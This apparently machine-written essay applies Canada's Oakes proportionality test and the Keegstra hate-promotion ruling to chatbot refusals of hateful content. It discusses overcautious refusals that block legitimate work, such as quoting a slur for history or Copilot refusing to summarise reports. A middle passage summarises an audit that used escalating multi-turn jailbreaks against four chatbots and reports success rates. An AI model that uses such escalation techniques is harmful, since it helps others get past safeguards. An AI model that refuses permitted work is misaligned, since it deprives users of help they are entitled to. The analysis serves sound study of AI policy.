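# The Oakes proportionality test and AI refusals of hateful content

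## The Oakes test and how a model refuses

The Oakes test is a series of questions that Canadian courts use to decide whether a law that restricts a constitutional right is justified. It is named after *R. v. Oakes*, a drug case the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1986. Courts have since applied it to Sunday closing laws, publication bans and, in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the crime of wilfully promoting hatred. One can also ask the same questions about an AI chatbot's rule against writing hateful content.

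The rights at stake come from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, in force since 1982. Section 2(b) protects everyone's freedom to think, believe and express themselves, and it extends to the press and other media. Section 1 guarantees all the Charter's rights but lets governments limit them, provided that each limit is reasonable, is "prescribed by law" and can be "demonstrably justified" in a free and democratic society. The United States Bill of Rights has no such clause.

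A Charter case therefore has two stages. The person challenging a law must first show that it limits a right, and the government must then justify the limit. In expression cases, the first stage is usually short. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(b)*, a guide to the case law, courts treat any activity that conveys or tries to convey meaning as expression, and they do not withdraw protection because the content is offensive or false. Section 2(b) excludes violence and threats of violence but covers hate speech, so nearly all of the legal argument about hateful expression takes place under section 1.

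### The steps in order

Chief Justice Brian Dickson, who wrote the main judgment in *Oakes*, set out what a government must show:

1. The objective must be "of sufficient importance to warrant overriding a constitutionally protected right or freedom". At a minimum it has to relate to a concern that is pressing and substantial in a free and democratic society.
2. The measure must have a *rational connection* to that objective. Dickson's phrase was "carefully designed to achieve the objective in question", and a measure that is arbitrary, unfair or based on irrational considerations fails.
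3. The measure must meet the requirement of *minimal impairment*, which means that it restricts the right "as little as possible".
4. In the *final balancing*, the harm the measure does must be in proportion to the objective. The worse the harm, the more important the objective has to be.

A government has to pass every step, so one failure is enough to sink the law.

The court measures both the connection and the impairment against the government's objective, so judges are strict about how the government describes it. The Department of Justice Canada's companion guide, *Section 1*, collects the main rules. The objective must be the real one, it must be the objective of the restriction itself rather than of the whole statute, and it must be reasonably specific. The government also can't simply restate the means as the objective. If the stated objective of a ban on some kind of speech were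 "to stop that kind of speech", the ban would connect to it perfectly and no alternative could achieve it as well, so the ban would automatically pass both of those steps.

The courts accept a measure as impairing a right "as little as possible" if it falls within a range of reasonable options. A government need not adopt a gentler measure that would do the job less well. According to the Department of Justice Canada, it must show that no less restrictive means would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". It should also provide evidence of why it did not choose the gentler measures.

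The burden of proof lies on whoever wants to uphold the limit, usually the government. Dickson inferred this from the text, which makes rights the rule and limits the exception, and from the word "demonstrably", which puts the burden on the party seeking the exception. The standard is the civil one, a balance of probabilities. Dickson thought proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too strict for concepts such as reasonableness, but he wanted the civil standard applied rigorously, with "cogent and persuasive" evidence of the consequences of imposing or not imposing the limit. A court also needs to know what alternatives the legislators had. Dickson accepted that some elements may be too obvious to need evidence, but it is hard to decide how far that exception extends when the harm in question is the spread of hatred.

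### Why the law in *Oakes* failed

The police found David Edwin Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, and found $619.45 in a further search. Oakes told them that he had bought ten vials for $150 for his own use and that the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. The Crown charged him with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking, which carried a maximum sentence of life in prison, compared with seven years for simple possession.

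Section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act made the difference between those two offences easy to prove. Once the court had found that the accused possessed the drug, it presumed that he meant to traffic in it unless he proved otherwise on a balance of probabilities. If he raised only a reasonable doubt, the court still had to convict him. The Supreme Court of Canada held without hesitation that this violated the presumption of innocence, which section 11(d) of the Charter protects.

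The remaining question was whether section 1 justified the law. The government's objective was to curb drug trafficking by making traffickers easier to convict, and Dickson accepted it as pressing and substantial, which he thought was largely self-evident. But the law failed the rational connection step. Possessing a very small quantity of a drug gives no ground for inferring an intention to sell it. Section 8 drew that inference regardless of quantity, so it could brand as traffickers people guilty only of possession. Dickson called the presumption overinclusive and added that the possible life sentence made this more serious. Because it failed this step, section 8 ceased to have any force, and Dickson did not go on to consider minimal impairment or the final balancing.

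A court today would probably reach the same result by different reasoning. In *R. v. Laba* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a presumption passes the rational connection step if it is a logical method of pursuing the legislature's objective. The Court moved the question of whether the presumed fact follows from the proven one to a later step. The Department of Justice Canada records that judges now describe rational connection as "not particularly onerous". A limit generally passes if one can reasonably suppose that it may further the goal, and if some of the law's applications do so. Courts consider complaints that a law covers too many people under minimal impairment.

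The change matters for chatbots because their refusal rules can rest on a presumption like the one in section 8. A system that refuses every request containing a racial slur treats the word as evidence of a hateful purpose, much as section 8 treated possession of a vial of drugs as evidence of trafficking. A historian or moderator who needs to quote the slur is in Oakes's position. They could attack the rule as irrational under the 1986 reasoning, but under the present reasoning they would do better to concede that it stops some hateful requests and argue that it stops too many others.

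### Counting actual benefits

Under Dickson's original wording of the final balancing step, the court weighed the harm a measure does against the importance of its *objective*. This left a gap, because an objective can be very important even if the measure does almost nothing to achieve it.

The gap became apparent in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canadian Broadcasting Corp. v. Dagenais et al* (1994). Four members of a Catholic order, the Christian Brothers, faced charges of physically and sexually abusing boys in their care. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation planned to show *The Boys of St. Vincent*, a four-hour mini-series with a similar story. To protect their trials, a judge banned the broadcast across Canada until they were over. The Ontario Court of Appeal narrowed the ban to Ontario and one Montreal station, and the Supreme Court then set it aside. A fair trial was an important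 objective, but no one had properly considered other ways of securing one, such as moving or adjourning the trials, sequestering the jurors or instructing them firmly.

Chief Justice Antonio Lamer used the case to reword the last step. The harm must still be in proportion to the objective, but there must also be "proportionality between the deleterious and the salutary effects of the measures", which means the court compares the harm done with the good done. Lamer reasoned that if a publication ban brings only limited benefits in practice, its harm to free expression may outweigh them, however important fair trials are. Douglas and Dunsmuir (1998), in *Charter of Rights and Freedoms*, a briefing for Canada's Parliament, reasonably present this as a clarification of *Oakes*, but it could decide a case where the measure's effectiveness is doubtful.

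According to the Department of Justice Canada, only one law has passed every earlier step at the Supreme Court and then failed the final balancing, in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016). Most of the dispute is over minimal impairment or the earlier steps.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal here means that a model or product declines to produce content a user has requested. The user sees a polite sentence or an answer that breaks off. Several different mechanisms can cause a refusal. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes them in a McGill University study of four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI).

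The deepest layer is trained behaviour. Late in training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that it tends to decline certain requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The resulting tendency stays with the model wherever it is used, including in every app that other companies build on it. It is only a tendency, though, and nobody can read a list of forbidden subjects from the weights. Steel and colleagues cite research that found this training mainly shapes the opening words of a response and breaks down under pressure over several turns of conversation.

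A company can place filters, which are separate automated classifiers, around the model. A request filter runs before the model answers, so it can examine only the user's words. An output filter examines what the model writes and can block the answer or stop it midway. The company can adjust or remove a filter without retraining the model.

Each product can also have its own rules. A company may put hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, require a login, or check the user's age. These rules can make a children's tutor much stricter than a novelist's writing tool, even if both run on the same model.

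Because the outer layers are optional, the same model can behave differently depending on how a person reaches it. Most people use a consumer app or website. Software developers usually connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API), where the company may leave most of the extra filters off. Steel and colleagues tested both routes where they could. They used a second AI model to play a determined user, who began each conversation innocently and escalated towards a harmful request, and a third to judge whether the chatbot had fully complied. Of 420 attempts, 145 (about 35%) succeeded.

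Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 38% in the app. Gemini's rate was slightly higher in the app, at 67%, than through the API, at 62%. Attacks on Anthropic's Haiku, a version of Claude, succeeded in only 2% of API runs. Meta AI had no public API at the time, and attacks on its app succeeded in 5% of runs because a filter blocked most attacks before the model could answer.

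These numbers pool six kinds of harm, from self-harm to terrorism, and fomenting hatred is only one of them, so they are not success rates for hateful content. The ChatGPT comparison is also hard to interpret. Steel and colleagues point out that the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they reached through the API, and sometimes a stronger one, so the extra safeguards, the change of model, or both may explain the gap. The audit also counted only the harmful requests that got through. Meta AI's 5% is impressive on that measure, but it does not show how many legitimate requests the same filter turned away, and the researchers call its approach blunt.

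The layers make the Oakes test difficult to apply in a way the judges in 1986 did not face, because section 8 was a published text, identical for every accused. A company's "limit" is the combination of training, filters and product rules in effect when the user types, and some of it is hidden. A defence of the trained behaviour may not cover the filter in front of it, and evidence from the API may be of little use in assessing the app. The company would have to specify which refusals it was defending, and in which product, before it could argue that they were effective or narrow.

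The Charter restrains governments, and a chatbot company is a private business, so ordinarily no one can make the company justify its refusals of hateful content under section 1. But suppose it accepted the burden that section 1 places on a government, and had to show its objective, its evidence and the alternatives it rejected. Which steps of its defence would hold?

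## How Keegstra upheld the hate-promotion offence

The closest model for such a defence is *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), in which the government used the Oakes test to defend the law against promoting hatred before the Supreme Court of Canada. The government won four to three. The majority and the dissenters both applied the test and agreed that the government's objective was important, but they disagreed about how valuable the speech was, whether the law worked, how much speech it covered and whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

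### The teacher and the offence

James Keegstra taught high school in Eckville, a small town in Alberta, from the early 1970s until his dismissal in 1982. He told his students that Jews were "treacherous" and "power hungry", that they were responsible for wars, depressions and revolutions, and that they had made up the Holocaust to win sympathy. He gave good marks to students who repeated this in essays and exams, and poor marks to those who did not. In 1984 the Crown charged him with the hate-promotion offence, now section 319(2) of the Criminal Code, and a jury convicted him.

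Parliament had created the offence in 1970, largely on the advice of the Cohen Committee, a group of academics and public figures who had reported on hate propaganda in 1966. The offence applies to anyone who "wilfully promotes hatred against any identifiable group" by communicating statements outside private conversation. In 1990 an identifiable group meant a section of the public distinguished by colour, race, religion or ethnic origin. The maximum sentence was two years in prison, and no prosecution could begin without the Attorney General's consent.

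Section 319(3) listed four defences. A court could not convict the accused if:

- he proved that the statements were true;
- in good faith, he expressed or argued for an opinion on a religious subject;
- the statements were relevant to a subject of public interest, its discussion was for the public benefit, and he had reasonable grounds for believing the statements true;
- in good faith, he meant to point out material that produces hatred so that someone would remove it.

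The last defence would cover, for example, someone who reads out a hateful leaflet at a council meeting to complain about it.

Keegstra argued that the offence violated his freedom of expression. The trial judge, Justice Quigley, rejected this argument before the jury heard the case. He thought the law promoted free expression, because people who fear hatred may be afraid to speak. The Alberta Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed and struck the offence down. Justice Kerans, who wrote its judgment, reasoned that victims can bear abuse if the community rejects it, but not once people start to hate them. He would have let the state punish only speech that had produced hatred, whereas section 319(2) also covered people who tried to promote hatred and failed.

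Chief Justice Dickson wrote for the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada, four years after he set out the test in *Oakes*. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote the main dissent, which Justice Sopinka joined, and Justice La Forest agreed with her about freedom of expression. All seven judges held that the offence limited freedom of expression under section 2(b), since Parliament's purpose was to stop people from conveying a meaning.

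They also agreed that the objective was pressing and substantial. Dickson, relying heavily on the Cohen Committee, described two kinds of harm. Hate propaganda humiliates the people it targets, who may respond by avoiding outsiders or trying to blend in with the majority. It can also persuade others, sometimes without their noticing, since a listener who rejects the message may still feel there is some truth in it. The committee had considered the problem serious but not close to a crisis. Dickson found further support in the Charter's provisions on equality and multiculturalism, and in two treaties that oblige Canada to prohibit racist propaganda. McLachlin accepted that the objective could justify some limits on expression but objected to the means.

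### How much the speech is worth

The *Oakes* test has no step for assessing how valuable the restricted speech is. Dickson considered its value before rational connection, because he thought judges should not treat every kind of expression as equally important. He borrowed the idea from McLachlin's own judgment earlier that year on rules against advertising by dentists. She had said that such restrictions "might be easier to justify" because the advertisements had little to do with politics or personal fulfilment.

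Canadian courts usually say that expression deserves protection because it helps people find the truth, take part in democracy and develop as individuals. Dickson argued that hate propaganda contributes little to any of these goals.

On truth, he accepted the usual argument against censorship, that nobody can be certain which ideas are right. But he thought a statement loses value as we become more certain it is false, and he saw "very little chance" that statements intended to promote hatred are true. On personal development, he admitted that the law frustrates the speaker. But he said people also develop through belonging to a cultural or religious group, and the speaker's message is that members of some groups should not be able to develop in this way.

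Dickson found the democratic value of expression harder to address, because hate propaganda is usually political. He conceded that strong language is unavoidable in politics and that the offence silences a few people. But he reasoned that democratic participation depends on treating all citizens as worthy of respect, and that hate propaganda promotes a society that denies some of them that respect. He did not call hate propaganda worthless. He acknowledged that a clash with extreme views may keep the truth alive, and that a society which accepts one restriction may slide into others. He concluded only that limits on this kind of expression are easier to justify than most.

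McLachlin thought this sort of reasoning was circular. If you assume from the start that the speech is dangerous and has no value, it is easy to conclude that none of the reasons for protecting speech apply to it. She was answering lawyers who wanted to exclude hate propaganda from section 2(b) altogether, but her point also bears on Dickson's argument. Keegstra's lessons were an easy case, but the offence had to be justified for every case it covered. McLachlin took an example from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, in which an Indigenous leader, frustrated by the government's failure to recognise land claims, makes bitter comments about white people. That speech might promote hatred, but it is also about a serious political grievance.

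Some legal scholars think judges should not assess the value of speech. In the 2023 article *Freedom of Expression*, Hutchison argues that judges who rank speech by its value will inevitably bring in their own political preferences. He would have them treat all expression as equally valuable and compare the severity of the restriction with the harm it prevents. He admits that judgments about harm can be subjective too. He agrees with the outcome in *Keegstra*, so he evidently thinks courts can uphold the offence without first deciding that the speech has little value.

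Dickson's low estimate of the expression's value is convincing for what Keegstra taught. It is right for everything the offence covers only if the offence is narrow enough, and Dickson had not yet shown that it was. When he later argued that the offence was narrow, he relied partly on "the discounted value of the expression at issue", so each conclusion supports the other. If the offence catches the Indigenous leader as well as Keegstra, both conclusions are doubtful.

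### Whether the offence does any good

Dickson thought it "would be difficult to deny" that suppressing hate propaganda reduces the harm it causes. McLachlin at least doubted this, and they disagreed over three objections.

One objection was that prosecutions give hate-mongers publicity. Ernst Zundel, whom the Crown had prosecuted for the separate crime of spreading false news, said that his court battle had given him "a million dollars worth of publicity". The accused may also attract sympathy as one person facing the state, and some defendants seem to enjoy being martyrs.

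In reply, Dickson argued that a criminal law and the trials held under it are themselves "a form of expression" through which society publicly condemns hatred. Newspaper coverage of a trial spreads this message along with the accused's opinions. The prosecution reassures members of the targeted groups that the state rejects the hate-monger's ideas, and it reminds everyone else that people are of equal worth. The public hears the same message even if the convicted man thinks of himself as a martyr.

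This argument changes what counts as success. A trial that spreads the accused's views may fail to reduce the amount of hate propaganda, but if the law also aims to reassure his targets and affirm equality, it may partly succeed even if he goes on publishing. McLachlin accepted some of this, writing that prosecutions may strengthen people's belief that the community values them, and that the views of "a malicious few" are not those of the population as a whole.

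McLachlin also objected that suppressing hate propaganda might make it more believable. The case for the offence assumes that some listeners are gullible enough to believe the propaganda, and she suggested that the same listeners might decide there must be some truth in it if the government was trying to suppress it. Dickson doubted this, pointing out that banning pornography doesn't dignify it and that nobody admires a libel because the law forbids it. These comparisons are not very close, because antisemitic propaganda often includes a theory about why the authorities want to silence it, which a libel usually doesn't. McLachlin quoted a leaflet from *R. v. Andrews*, a case the Court heard together with *Keegstra*. The leaflet's author treated the fact that Holocaust denial "can land you in jail" as a sign of how deep the supposed hoax went.

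The last objection was that similar laws had failed in Germany before Hitler. McLachlin quoted the civil liberties lawyer Alan Borovoy, who counted more than two hundred prosecutions for antisemitic speech in the fifteen years before Hitler took power. The leading Jewish organisation of the time thought the authorities had mishandled no more than 10% of the cases. There is also some evidence that the Nazis used their trials to win supporters.

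Dickson answered that nobody expects a hate propaganda law to prevent a Holocaust by itself. He said that conditions particular to Germany had made the Nazis' rise possible, and that such a law is one part of a society's effort against racism. West Germany had drawn the opposite lesson from its history and added new offences as recently as 1985. Britain, New Zealand, Sweden, the Netherlands and India had comparable laws.

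These exchanges reflected a disagreement about how much proof the government needed. McLachlin relied on *R. v. Morgentaler* (1988), in which the Court struck down an abortion law and Dickson wrote that the law's procedures, meant to protect women's health, might endanger it. She thought section 319(2) might also work against its own purpose, and called its connection to its goals "tenuous". Dickson conceded that the effect of the offence was "impossible to define with exact precision" but said that this was true of many laws. Weinrib's comment on the case, *Hate Promotion in a Free and Democratic Society* (1991), describes the majority's approach under section 1 as normative and the dissent's as empirical. The majority asked which values a free and democratic society should uphold, while the dissent wanted proof that the offence worked.

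Neither side had much evidence. Zundel had an interest in claiming that his trial had been a success. Germany is a single example, and no one can know how the Nazis would have done without the prosecutions. Dickson cited no study of whether Canada had less hate propaganda after 1970 than it would have had otherwise. The 1984 parliamentary report that he quoted to show the seriousness of the problem in fact found a recent upsurge. The offence would easily pass the lenient version of rational connection that courts use today, but passing would not show how much good it does.

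### How narrow the offence is

Dickson spent longest on minimal impairment. He said Parliament had to tailor the offence carefully because it could send people to prison. Critics argued that the offence was so broad and vague that it would punish merely unpopular speech. Dickson answered by going through the section almost word by word and giving each term a narrow meaning.

Dickson began with the exclusion of private conversation. A person who expresses hatred to a friend commits no offence, even in a public place, and neither does someone who is accidentally overheard making a remark they meant to be private. Otherwise the offence covers every medium and location, which Dickson thought was right because the harm does not depend on the medium.

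The most important word in the offence is "wilfully", whose meaning comes from the Ontario Court of Appeal's decision in *R. v. Buzzanga and Durocher* (1979). French speakers in Essex County, Ontario, wanted the school board to build a French-language high school but faced local opposition. Two men who identified with the French speakers handed out leaflets attacking French Canadians. They said the leaflet was satire and that they hoped the outrage would push the government to act. The trial judge equated "wilfully" with an intention to create "controversy, furor and an uproar", and convicted them.

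Justice Martin overturned the convictions and ordered a new trial. He held that a person promotes hatred wilfully only if he wants to promote it, or foresees that something he does for another purpose is certain or substantially certain to promote it. Wanting to cause an uproar is not enough, nor is carelessly risking that someone will come to hate. Dickson adopted this reading and called it "an invaluable means" of keeping the offence from covering speech that is offensive but acceptable. The leaflets in the case looked like hate propaganda, but whether they were criminal depended on what the two men had meant to achieve.

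Dickson took "promotes", which is *fomenter* in the French version of the law, to mean actively stirring up hatred, which is more than simple encouragement. The target must be a group rather than an individual. He read "hatred" as an extreme emotion associated with "vilification and detestation". Since a judge or jury has to infer the speaker's purpose largely from his words, Dickson worried that they might find hatred wherever they were offended. He therefore said judges should warn jurors, and themselves, not to infer an intention to promote hatred just because the expression is distasteful.

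Three of the four defences mostly make clear what the offence already excludes, since, as Dickson observed, a person who speaks in good faith or on an honest belief will rarely be trying to promote hatred. The fourth defence, truth, can also protect someone who did intend to promote hatred. Dickson doubted that the Charter required Parliament to offer it. He saw no need to extend it to people who were honestly mistaken about the facts, since they had still intended to promote hatred.

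Requiring the accused to prove truth on a balance of probabilities violated the presumption of innocence, as the rule in *Oakes* had, but the majority upheld the requirement. Oakes had to disprove intent to traffic, the core of the crime, whereas Keegstra had to prove truth only after the Crown had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that he wilfully promoted hatred. McLachlin and Sopinka would have struck this requirement down too. In their view, if truth and falsity are hard to prove, the difficulty should fall on the state, which has more resources.

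Dickson also rejected Kerans's argument that the government should have to prove that somebody actually came to hate, for three reasons. The requirement would leave out the psychological injury to the people under attack, which happens whether or not anyone is persuaded. It would make the offence nearly useless, because it is so hard to trace a person's hatred to a particular statement. And Parliament may punish people for creating a serious risk, as it does with drunk driving. McLachlin thought the lack of this requirement also made the offence broad, but she would not strike the law down for that reason. She thought that "proving" that listeners had been moved to hatred had "a fictitious air about it".

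### The chilling effect

McLachlin did not believe Dickson's definitions would keep the offence narrow. She noted that a dictionary definition of "hatred" runs from malevolence down to "active dislike". Jurors infer hatred from the words in front of them, and they are more likely to do so when the speech is unpopular. She also did not think "wilfully" would protect sincere people. Someone may believe that what he says about a group is true and important, and want others to dislike the group for that reason. The defences would not reliably protect him, because many political opinions cannot be proved true or false, and judges have no obvious way of deciding whether a political theory is reasonable or whether discussing it is good for the public.

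McLachlin's larger argument was that the offence could silence people who never come to court. When the boundary of a crime is unclear, law-abiding people who might be close to it will keep quiet to be safe, which lawyers call the *chilling effect*. She thought a novelist might avoid creating a character like Shylock, a scientist might drop research on differences between ethnic groups, and people might hold back in debates about immigration or language rights. The criminal law makes this worse because ordinary people are so anxious to avoid it. A committed hate-monger may not mind a trial, and may even welcome one, so on this view the offence mainly deters people whom Parliament had no wish to silence.

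She supported this by citing past actions by officials. Police had arrested people for handing out pamphlets with the words "Yankee Go Home". Border officials had held up Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* and a film about Nelson Mandela. Dickson found these incidents worrying but blamed the officials, who had no power under section 319(2) to do this. He also pointed out that the border cases arose under a customs law with similar wording. He thought the remedy was a clear statement from the Court that the offence covers only extreme and intentional hatred.

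That is a good answer for an accused person with a lawyer, but it is less useful to a novelist or small publisher, who is unlikely to read the judgment and may know only that promoting hatred is a crime. McLachlin, however, had no measure of how many people had kept quiet, and said only that her fears were "not entirely speculative". She also reported that there had been no convictions apart from those before the Court. This could mean that prosecutors had used the offence sparingly, or that it had achieved too little to justify the anxiety it caused.

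### Whether something milder would do

Even a narrowly defined crime may be unnecessary if a less severe measure would work. The critics proposed education, as well as human rights laws under which a tribunal can try to reach a settlement before ordering someone to stop spreading hateful messages.

McLachlin thought human rights laws were better suited to the problem. They aim to repair the harm rather than punish, and the speaker has a reason to cooperate. A tribunal can also tell him exactly what he must stop saying before he faces any consequences, so vague wording in the law does less damage. Following Borovoy, she added that the threat of prosecution may make people less willing to settle. Most human rights law dealt with discriminatory acts, such as refusing to hire someone, and she argued that if criminal punishment was inappropriate for those acts, it could hardly be appropriate for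 words.

Dickson agreed that several measures were necessary and that the hate-promotion offence would play a limited part. But he held that section 1 does not always confine the government to the least intrusive option. The government may use a harsher measure, alone or with others, if that measure is not redundant and furthers the objective "in ways that alternative responses could not". He said that a criminal law can deter and punish a stubborn offender who would be unmoved by a tribunal's order, and that it sends a stronger message of condemnation. He saw no reason to assume that the authorities would always use the harshest measure.

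Dickson therefore used the message of condemnation twice, first to show that the offence helps and then to show that the alternatives could not fully replace it. If the aim includes condemning hatred as strongly as possible, a milder measure will always fall short in that respect because it is milder. The Supreme Court of Canada did not have to decide how far a government could take this argument, because the majority had already found the offence narrow and the government could also point to offenders whom a tribunal could not stop.

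### The final balancing

Dickson's earlier findings had largely settled this stage. He had found that the offence restricted speech of low value and little else, so he considered the harm to free expression "not of a most serious nature". He weighed that harm against the "enormous importance" of the objective, reasoning that few aims are as central to a free and democratic society as reducing racism. He concluded that the effects of the offence did not outweigh its advantages.

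McLachlin called the same step a cost-benefit analysis. She thought the offence directly restricted the opinions people could express, in art and politics as well as in propaganda, and threatened them with prison. She contrasted this with the restriction in *Irwin Toy*, a 1989 case about television advertising aimed at children, where the only free-expression interest was the right to make a profit. She judged the benefits of the offence by what it was likely to achieve rather than what Parliament hoped for, and found them doubtful.

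Four years later, *Dagenais* brought actual benefits into the final balancing, which is closer to McLachlin's approach than to Dickson's. The offence could still survive today, because the comfort that Dickson thought prosecutions gave to targeted groups is also a benefit. But a government could rely less on the importance of fighting racism and would have to say more about what the offence had accomplished.

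The majority reversed the Court of Appeal and sent the case back for a decision on Keegstra's remaining grounds of appeal. The majority's reasoning depends on six premises. Anyone using that reasoning to defend another rule, such as a chatbot's refusal to write hateful content, would need to show that the premises also hold for that rule. McLachlin accepted the premise about harm and disputed the others.

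1. Hateful expression does serious harm to its targets and to society, and one may act on the risk without tracing anyone's hatred to a particular text.
2. The expression that the rule restricts contributes little to truth, democracy or personal development.
3. The rule restricts very little else. For the hate-promotion offence, this depends on a court finding that a particular person meant to stir up extreme hatred, and that he did so outside private conversation.
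4. The rule does some good, and one can establish this by reasoning and experience, without measurements. Part of the good is the condemnation that the public sees in a criminal law and a trial.
5. The rule achieves something that milder measures could not.
6. The objective is important enough to outweigh the loss to free expression, even though nobody knows exactly how large the benefit is.

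## Whether a company's refusal needs this kind of justification

A chatbot company could argue that it does not have to justify its refusals as a government must justify limits on expression, because the Charter binds governments and the company is not one. It could add that freedom of expression protects people from interference without entitling them to help, that a user it turns away can still write the text himself, and that a company has its own interest in its product's output. All of this is at least partly true, and the point about governments would usually be enough to win in a Canadian court. The argument is weaker on the separate question of whether the company owes the public any reasons.

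### Whom the Charter binds

Section 32 applies the Charter to Parliament, the provincial legislatures, and the federal and provincial governments, and does not mention private parties. In *RWDSU v. Dolphin Delivery* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Charter does not govern an ordinary lawsuit between private parties. Purolator, a courier company, had locked out its workers, and their union planned to picket Dolphin Delivery, a firm it regarded as Purolator's ally. Dolphin obtained an injunction to prevent the picketing. The Court accepted that picketing is a form of expression, but found that the Charter did not apply because the injunction rested on judge-made common law and no government was involved in the dispute.

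Justice McIntyre added that judges should develop the common law in keeping with the Charter's fundamental values. This does little to help a refused user, who would still need an ordinary legal claim, such as breach of contract, for those values to influence. A chatbot's terms of service are unlikely to promise an answer to every request.

The Charter can still apply to a private body because of what it is doing. In *Eldridge v. British Columbia* (1997), deaf patients complained that hospitals did not provide sign language interpreters. The hospitals were not part of the government, but the Court held that the Charter governed them when they delivered medical services, because they were carrying out a specific government programme. It added that merely performing a "public function" is not enough.

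A company that chooses on its own to refuse hateful requests is not carrying out a government programme, and having many users does not make it a government under *Eldridge*. But if a province put the same chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, the province would be responsible for the rules it chose, because the Charter binds it.

### Interference and assistance

Even against a government, the right to free expression is mainly a right not to be interfered with. In *Haig v. Canada* (1993), a man who had moved from Ontario to Quebec could not vote in the 1992 referendums on constitutional reform, because the federal vote was not held in Quebec and he had not lived there long enough to vote in Quebec's own. He argued that this violated his freedom of expression. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé rejected this argument, writing that section 2(b) "prohibits gags, but does not compel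 the distribution of megaphones".

The Court has since kept such claims narrow. In *Baier v. Alberta* (2007), it rejected a challenge to a law that stopped school employees from serving as elected school trustees unless they gave up their jobs. *Toronto v. Ontario* (2021) arose after Ontario cut the number of Toronto's wards from 47 to 25 in the middle of a city election campaign. Five of the nine judges treated the candidates as asking for a platform, and said such a claim succeeds only if meaningful expression would otherwise be "effectively precluded". The four dissenters thought that disrupting the campaign plainly interfered with expression.

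On this view, a chatbot is a tool for amplifying speech, and a company that declines to lend it silences nobody. The comparison with *Keegstra* supports the company, because Keegstra faced prison for what he communicated, whereas a refused user only gets a polite refusal and can still write the material in a word processor. Calling a refusal censorship without saying how much the user can still do overstates the loss.

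But *Haig* also helps the user. L'Heureux-Dubé said that a government that chooses to provide a means of expression must do so consistently with the Constitution. A city need not open a hall for public meetings, but if it does, it can't turn away one party's supporters at will. By analogy, nobody can demand that a company build a general-purpose writing tool, but once the company offers one to the public and advertises that it will help with almost anything, people can fairly ask how it chose the exceptions.

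The reply that users can write the text themselves also doesn't apply to users who want to read something rather than write it. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), a case about French-only shop signs, that freedom of expression protects listeners as well as speakers. A moderator who asks what a coded antisemitic phrase means, or a historian who wants a 1930s pamphlet translated, can't simply supply the answer himself. The loss is therefore greater when a company refuses to explain, translate or summarise than when it refuses to compose, and grouping all these requests under "hateful content" hides the difference.

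El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, gives an example from outside hate speech. She asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and refused again when she asked later. She concludes that refusal is "a site of power" rather than a neutral safeguard, and asks what would happen to someone whose employer or country allowed only Copilot.

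This is one person's experience with two documents. It also weakens her point about power, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all responded to her request. A single company has limited control over what people can read if its competitors answer the requests it refuses. It has more control when the main products refuse the same things, or when a school or workplace permits only one of them. A company could measure this control by checking how often a refused user has a practical alternative.

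### The company's own voice

A company may also say that it simply does not want its product to produce racist propaganda. In Canada, corporations have freedom of expression, and forcing someone to speak can violate that freedom. In *Slaight Communications v. Davidson* (1989), an adjudicator ordered a radio station to give a dismissed employee a reference letter containing certain facts. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the order limited the station's expression but upheld it under section 1. A law that compelled a chatbot company to write racist pamphlets on request would be much harder to defend.

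The strength of the company's interest in refusing depends on whose words they are. If a novelist asks for a bigoted speech for a villain, few readers would attribute the bigotry to the company. A company that tells users they are responsible for what they generate also can't easily claim the same text as its own speech. It can still reasonably wish not to take part, much as a ghostwriter could decline to write Keegstra's lesson notes without having to justify the refusal. However, the company's policy applies to everyone who uses the product, not just one client.

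A company's right to refuse does not conflict with giving reasons for refusing. Using the Oakes test voluntarily would not compel the company to write anything. At worst, the company would find that it could not defend some of its refusals and would have to decide whether to keep them anyway.

### Why a company might adopt the test

In *A Bridge to Where?* (1994), the South African lawyer Etienne Mureinik hoped that his country, then leaving apartheid, would develop a "culture of justification", in which everyone expects those who exercise power to justify it. He contrasted this with a culture of authority, in which people obey because of the force behind the command. In *Proportionality and the Culture of Justification* (2011), Moshe Cohen-Eliya and Iddo Porat used the idea to explain the spread of proportionality tests such as *Oakes*. They argued that the tests suit a legal culture in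 which the government must have the authority to act and must also show that its action is reasonable.

So far, the company has defended its rule only by appealing to its authority as the model's owner to decide what the model writes. Someone who accepts Mureinik's ideal will find this incomplete, because ownership does not explain why the rule covers a slur in a history lesson. The test would require the company to explain such choices. It would also help the company, because a product team that has to list the alternatives it rejected may notice that it never considered any.

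I think a company owes less justification than a state does, and that the amount should rise with the number of people who have no good alternative. Mureinik was writing about states, which act in their citizens' name and whose laws people can't opt out of, whereas a chatbot user can cancel a subscription. That difference doesn't show that a company with hundreds of millions of users owes no justification.

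A more practical worry is that the test's vocabulary makes a commercial decision look like a court judgment. A company might refuse hateful content largely to protect its brand, then publish a document that follows the test's four steps and cites human dignity as the reason. Canadian courts require a government's stated objective to be its real one, but that rule is hard to enforce against a company that writes its own account of its motives.

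### The international version of the test

In 2011, the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a standard written with companies in mind. The principles are not binding law, but they state that every business should respect internationally recognised human rights by avoiding infringements and dealing with the harm it is involved in. A business should investigate its effects on rights, publish how it handles them, and help provide a remedy when it causes harm.

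Under the Principles, rights are a company's concern as well as a government's. This doesn't settle the question about megaphones, since a company can still argue that declining to help someone infringes no right. The Principles also protect the people whom hateful text attacks. A chatbot that produces propaganda against a minority may contribute to an infringement of their rights, so a company could cite the Principles to justify refusing to write such text as well as to justify writing it.

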